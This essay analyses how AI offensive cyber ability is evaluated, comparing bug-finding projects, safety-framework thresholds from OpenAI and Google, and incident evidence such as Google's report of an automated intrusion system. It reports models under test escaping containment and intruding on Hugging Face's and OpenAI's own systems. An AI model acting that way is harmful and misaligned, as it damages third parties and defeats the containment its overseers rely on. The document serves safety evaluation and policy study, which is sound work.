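News coverage made a broader claim than Google did. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an intrusion with no human involvement at any stage. In the sentence Otto quotes, Google says only that attackers had fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The server also held scripts for exploring networks and guessing passwords, but the published accounts do not establish whether the AI or a person ran them. Somebody had to build the system and presumably decide what to do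 with the stolen data.

The server contained data from victims, so at least some intrusions had succeeded. But Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). The accounts also omit the system's failures and costs. A note in its settings labelled it a "pilot", which suggests that the attacker was still trying it out. The attacker is described as Russian-speaking because of notes in Russian, and Google did not name a group or a government.

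Google found that tools of this kind "trade stealth for velocity". They leave unusual traffic and traces in code, which makes them easier to catch. That helps the defenders in the haulage example only if they can react before the agents finish. ITPro describes an earlier case from Google in which an attacker used AI to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in under six hours, which would leave little time to warn anyone.

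The finding about noise may also partly reflect how Google gets its evidence, because investigators are more likely to find attackers who leave many traces or forget to lock a server than careful ones. The Russian espionage group that kept rebuilding its malware was clearly trying to avoid detection, and Google expects the tools to become stealthier.

On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a language that many websites use, fixed two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. A test that counted attempted exploits would greatly overstate what such attackers can do.

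Google has a commercial interest in the subject, and its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces the findings together with the company's own AI defence product. But Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, was more restrained than that title. According to Matthews, he said attackers mostly still go after "known, unfixed issues", only much faster and on a larger scale. There is also support from outside the company, as Markovic reports an FBI warning that attackers have used ARTEX, a freely available AI tool for testing security, against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors since at least August.

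### Why incidents have supplied most of the evidence

Few real firms would let an attack run to the end, and realistic simulated firms take a lot of work to build. The UK institute spent five months on Zero Energy, a single network. Luo and colleagues could use 300 targets because each was a single server with nobody defending it.

Copying one realistic network a thousand times would not solve the problem, because a model that could break into one copy could probably break into most of them. Real firms differ, and an attacker profits by finding the weak ones. The test would also need defenders who can warn one another, since the table shows that a campaign's result can depend almost entirely on whether they do. Testers would have to guess how quickly a warning spreads and how many firms act on it, and those guesses could determine the result.

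Testers must also keep their models contained. OpenAI failed to do this in July 2026, when a model it was testing intruded on Hugging Face's systems.

AI developers and security companies collect evidence about real campaigns in the course of their work. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous attackers are now distinguished more by how well they coordinate AI agents than by their technical skill. A laboratory test with a fixed set of tools could not have found this, because the attackers built the tools themselves. Google DeepMind's 12,000 records of attempted misuse are useful for the same reason.

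But incidents are a poor source of success rates. Anthropic can't count attackers it failed to catch, or those who run a model on their own computers. Google can't tell how many servers like the one it found are properly secured. Attackers don't publish their costs or failures, so outsiders can't tell whether a campaign resembles the $2,500 intrusions in the example or the $23,000 ones.

Testers could measure some of this without a thousand networks. They could use existing cyber ranges to record how many minutes of human help a model needs and how often it falsely claims success. They could also run the same model against a dozen different networks with active defenders, and let the defenders of the later networks read the alerts from the earlier ones.

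## Whether the defensive purpose caused the gaps, and what safety testing added

The bug-finding projects' defensive purpose probably shaped what they counted. It is a much weaker explanation for why the public knew so little about AI-run attacks in 2024, because other people, some at the same companies, were already asking about attacks.

### Why a defender might stop at the flaw

Suppose the maker of Harrow's document viewer has 100 crash reports. Each flaw takes a day to fix, and an attacker could turn 20 of them into working exploits. Fixing everything takes 100 days. If it takes five days to find out whether a flaw is exploitable, checking all 100 and then fixing only the 20 exploitable ones takes 520 days. Checking first saves time only if each check takes less than 0.8 days. A company whose customers pay for a safe viewer therefore has a good reason not to measure exploitation.

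By the same arithmetic, measuring whether flaws can be exploited could later become worthwhile. If AI reduced the check to an hour of staff time, checking and fixing would take about 33 days in total, and the maker might want exploits to help decide what to repair first. It would have to accept some mistakes, since an AI's failure to exploit a flaw doesn't prove that nobody could.

Limits on what testers may do and the risks of publishing results also discourage tests of whole attacks. Bug-bounty rules usually require testers to stop once they have shown that a flaw exists. Irregular withheld the technical details of the zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found because the flaws might still be present in systems people use. A vendor that published a complete attack could help somebody repeat it, and might face a lawsuit or bad press. These risks are a plausible but undocumented motive for vendors'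 silence.

Attack tests can also go badly wrong, and they carry much more risk than checking whether a small program crashes. In the July 2026 incident, models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while staff secured its research systems.

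### The reasons project members gave

Few people behind the bug-finding projects have publicly explained why they chose their measures, and those who have gave different reasons. Glazunov and Brand considered automatic verification "key to reliable and reproducible benchmark results". They wrote that they wanted to monitor models' progress at offensive tasks, and they did not cite defenders' needs as a reason for automatic verification.

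Glazunov and Brand adapted their benchmark from Meta's researchers, and quote their explanation that better exploitation could help defenders set priorities and help attackers work faster, so somebody should monitor it. Meta's memory-corruption test also stopped at a crash. Both teams stated an interest in offence but chose the measure one would expect from defenders, and convenience explains this better than defensive framing does.

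Purpose clearly mattered elsewhere, as DARPA's scoring formula and the Chrome team's stated reason for counting bugs both show.

### Weak models and simple tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, states that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in cybersecurity, with or without safeguards. A team that built an expensive simulated network in 2024 would mostly have watched models fail, so teams had a reason to wait whether or not their purpose was defensive. These expected failures only partly justified waiting, because testers can still count the steps a model completes, as the UK institute did.

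Safety-motivated testers also relied on simple tasks. When Rodriguez and colleagues listed examples of safety evaluations in early 2025, they cited four works for CTF-style exercises and one each for uplift studies and cyber ranges. Their list was illustrative, so the proportions are only suggestive. But *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which assesses the dangers of leading models, still uses CTFs as its main method for studying uplift, though it tests autonomous attacks more ambitiously, in 32 environments.

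The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a "major evidence gap" about AI's hacking ability and attributes it to immature tests. For example, a model may fail a test at a point that a human partner could easily handle. Any tester would face this problem, whether or not they sell a product to defenders.

### Google on both sides in 2024

Google is close to a natural experiment, because in 2024 Google DeepMind both helped Project Zero build Big Sleep, which reported flaws, and published evaluations of dangerous capabilities by Phuong and colleagues. Rodriguez and colleagues cite those evaluations as an example of both cyber-range exercises and forecasting, in which researchers estimate how a model would change the cost or frequency of attacks.

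The people doing defensive bug-finding and those doing safety testing were subject to the same laws and could use the same company's models. They had different purposes and measured different things, which supports the view that a project's purpose shapes what it measures. The safety testing also shows that Google's interest in defence did not stop it from asking about offence.

The comparison is far from perfect. Big Sleep searched programs such as SQLite, which has no company network to break into or staff to deceive, so its builders could not have tested a whole attack just by running it longer. The teams also had different skills. Meta is a second counterexample because it studied AI help for novice attackers and autonomous attacks in July 2024 while also publishing tools for defenders.

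Safety testers were probably not responding to gaps the bug-finders had left, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their safety frameworks before Naptime's results appeared in June 2024. Project Zero began work on what became Naptime in mid-2023. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework that December, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, dates that framework to 17 May 2024 and lists cybersecurity among its subjects.

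### Evidence that could separate the explanations

All the explanations predict much the same behaviour for 2024, when a team would have counted crashes whether it cared only about defence, wanted an easy test or had a weak model. Their predictions differ for later years.

| Main cause | What one would expect | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive purpose | Bug-finding projects keep counting flaws and fixes after tests of whole attacks become practical | Chrome and Glasswing were still doing so in the second half of 2026 |
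| Ease of checking | Projects add exploit tests once good automatic checks exist | ExploitBench provided such checks for V8 in May 2026, but Chrome's July announcement included no exploit results |
| Weak models | Tests of whole attacks become more common as models start to succeed | The UK institute, Booz Allen and *AgentCyberRange* all published such tests in 2026 |
| Lack of permission | Tests stop at the flaw on real systems but continue in simulations | XBOW stops at the flaw, and cyber ranges go further |

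Chrome is a useful case because its security team could use ExploitBench's checks more easily than most, since V8 is part of the browser. The team's choice after only two months is weak evidence. If the team still reports only fixes in 2027, the difficulty of checking will be a weaker explanation. Internal planning documents would be better evidence, since they could show whether a team considered testing exploits and why it decided against it.

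On the present evidence, purpose is a better explanation of why projects still count bugs in 2026 than of why they started.

### How a safety framework turns a worry into a test

AI developers' safety frameworks start with a harm and work back to the abilities that could cause it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws and techniques used, the stages of the attack and its likely impact. One scenario might involve an unskilled thief who wants Harrow's contracts. The company would work out which stages the thief could not manage alone, such as writing the exploit or reaching the file server, and test whether its model could help the thief complete them. The model's ability to find new flaws would matter only if the thief needed a new flaw for the attack.

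A threshold then sets how capable a model must be before the company has to act. Both Astra models reached the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's framework. A model with suitable tools meets this threshold if it can produce, without human help, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if, given only a goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

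This wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI repeated it almost unchanged in August and September 2026. The company has said it will revise the framework.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), by contrast, a model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. It runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold below the level, so that a model should trigger a review before it reaches that level.

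OpenAI's threshold is easier to test because it describes what a model can do. Google's is closer to what people care about, but test scores aren't enough to determine whether a model has reached it. Somebody also has to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do.

Even OpenAI's wording leaves a lot to judgement. The framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the framework gives no details of the tests. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the threshold, its plain-language explanation referred to "many well-protected systems" but left out the requirement about all severity levels. OpenAI's published examples cover only a few targets.

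### What the thresholds leave out

A safety purpose can narrow measurement too. OpenAI's framework addresses severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If all 1,000 haulage firms in the earlier example each paid a $20,000 ransom, the total would be $20 million, far below that threshold. OpenAI says it has other protections against smaller harms, but a test designed for this framework doesn't have to detect a model that makes ordinary theft much easier.

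The cyber thresholds also focus less on novices than the biology thresholds do. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help. It meets the "High" threshold for cybersecurity if it automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model could make novices far more capable without doing either. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* later described the same level more broadly, to include models that "meaningfully assist" with complex intrusions.

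OpenAI also postponed part of the question about campaigns. Its 2025 risk framework listed "Long-range Autonomy", which includes carrying out a long cyberattack without human direction, as a subject for research. The company did not think it understood the risk well enough to apply the full system of thresholds. A defensive purpose can't easily explain that decision, because the framework exists to identify dangers.

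OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, comes closer to addressing the missing questions. Its second tier for cyber offence covers substantial help to small organisations, and its third gives "self-directed campaign orchestration" as an example. It also includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The document names these dangers but describes no trial with novices or test of a campaign to measure them.

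### What happened when a model crossed a threshold

Safety test results can force a company to act. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had not yet given Astra a Critical rating, which under the 2025 framework would have required it to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

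The Hugging Face incident and the Astra results led OpenAI to strengthen its controls. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August and expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later with extra safeguards.

The tests changed how OpenAI trained and released a model. A list of flaws that Astra had found would have been weaker grounds for those decisions, because it would not have shown whether the model could exploit them. Outsiders can still reasonably doubt whether a company should decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough, particularly when a delay costs it money.

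### Who else would have asked

Some of the same evidence would probably have appeared even if nobody had tested AI for safety reasons. The middle two columns of the table below list documented facts, and the last column is a judgement.

| Question | Who tested it | Who supported the work | Would a commercial or military tester have done so soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attacks | Google DeepMind, the UK institute, Irregular, Booz Allen | AI developers, the UK government, Booz Allen | Very likely |
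| Help for novices | Meta, RAND | Meta, the UK institute | Probably not in public |
| Autonomous campaigns | Anthropic and Google, mainly by investigating incidents | The companies themselves | Likely for incidents, less likely for controlled tests |

Booz Allen's index is the best evidence for the first judgement. The firm had a commercial reason to test whole attacks, and it published its results within months of the UK institute's April results. Safety testing may have advanced public knowledge by less than a year, though the lead could have been longer if Booz Allen benefited from earlier safety work. Armed forces also have an interest in testing attacks, and DARPA was scoring automated ones a decade earlier. But a military that learned how well AI could attack might well keep its findings secret, so safety testers probably contributed more by publishing their results than by being the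 first to investigate.

The trials with novices would have been harder to replace. Security companies mostly want to know how much AI helps professionals, who are their customers. Hack The Box did compare teams with and without AI, but the teams chose which group to join. RAND's trial needed 157 people, many of whom would spend hours without succeeding, and its results don't help anyone sell a product. An army might study how quickly AI can make recruits useful, but it would have little reason to publish the results.

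Safety testing has added least to the evidence on attack campaigns. Google sells security services and would probably have published its discovery of an automated attack system even without a safety framework. Anthropic's motives are harder to separate, because it has to police its accounts and also presents itself as concerned with safety.

### What attack tests miss about defence

Tests of AI-enabled attack also rarely measure how much the same AI could help defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, argues that developers should evaluate both uses. Rodriguez and colleagues add that a company can't tell from an AI's high score on a reverse-engineering challenge whether to buy new protection or change how it responds to intrusions.

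Suppose a model breaks into a copy of Harrow's network in 15 of 20 attempts. Harrow's IT contractor then uses the same model to find and close the weak points, and a second set of attacks succeeds only twice. Publishing only the first result would overstate the danger to firms that do this work, though it would be about right for firms that don't.

There may be many such firms. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that old code and organisational inertia will limit how much AI helps "trailing-edge organizations", which already neglect basic security. This argument is convincing where protection depends on the victim, as with weak passwords or a forgotten server. It is less convincing for software that updates itself. If Chrome's developers fix a flaw, Harrow's bookkeeper can receive the fix even if Harrow has no security plan.

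Safety frameworks take some account of defence. Google recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for a model that reaches its cyber threshold, partly because automated defences might limit the damage if somebody stole it. The framework includes no measurements to support this assumption about how defenders would respond.

By 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were finding bugs for defenders and testing their models for danger. OpenAI calls helping defenders find and fix flaws "a central pillar of our safety approach". The two activities can produce the same results. During its exploit tests, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8. OpenAI presented them as evidence of how dangerous the model could be, whereas a bug-finding project would have added them to its count of bugs found.
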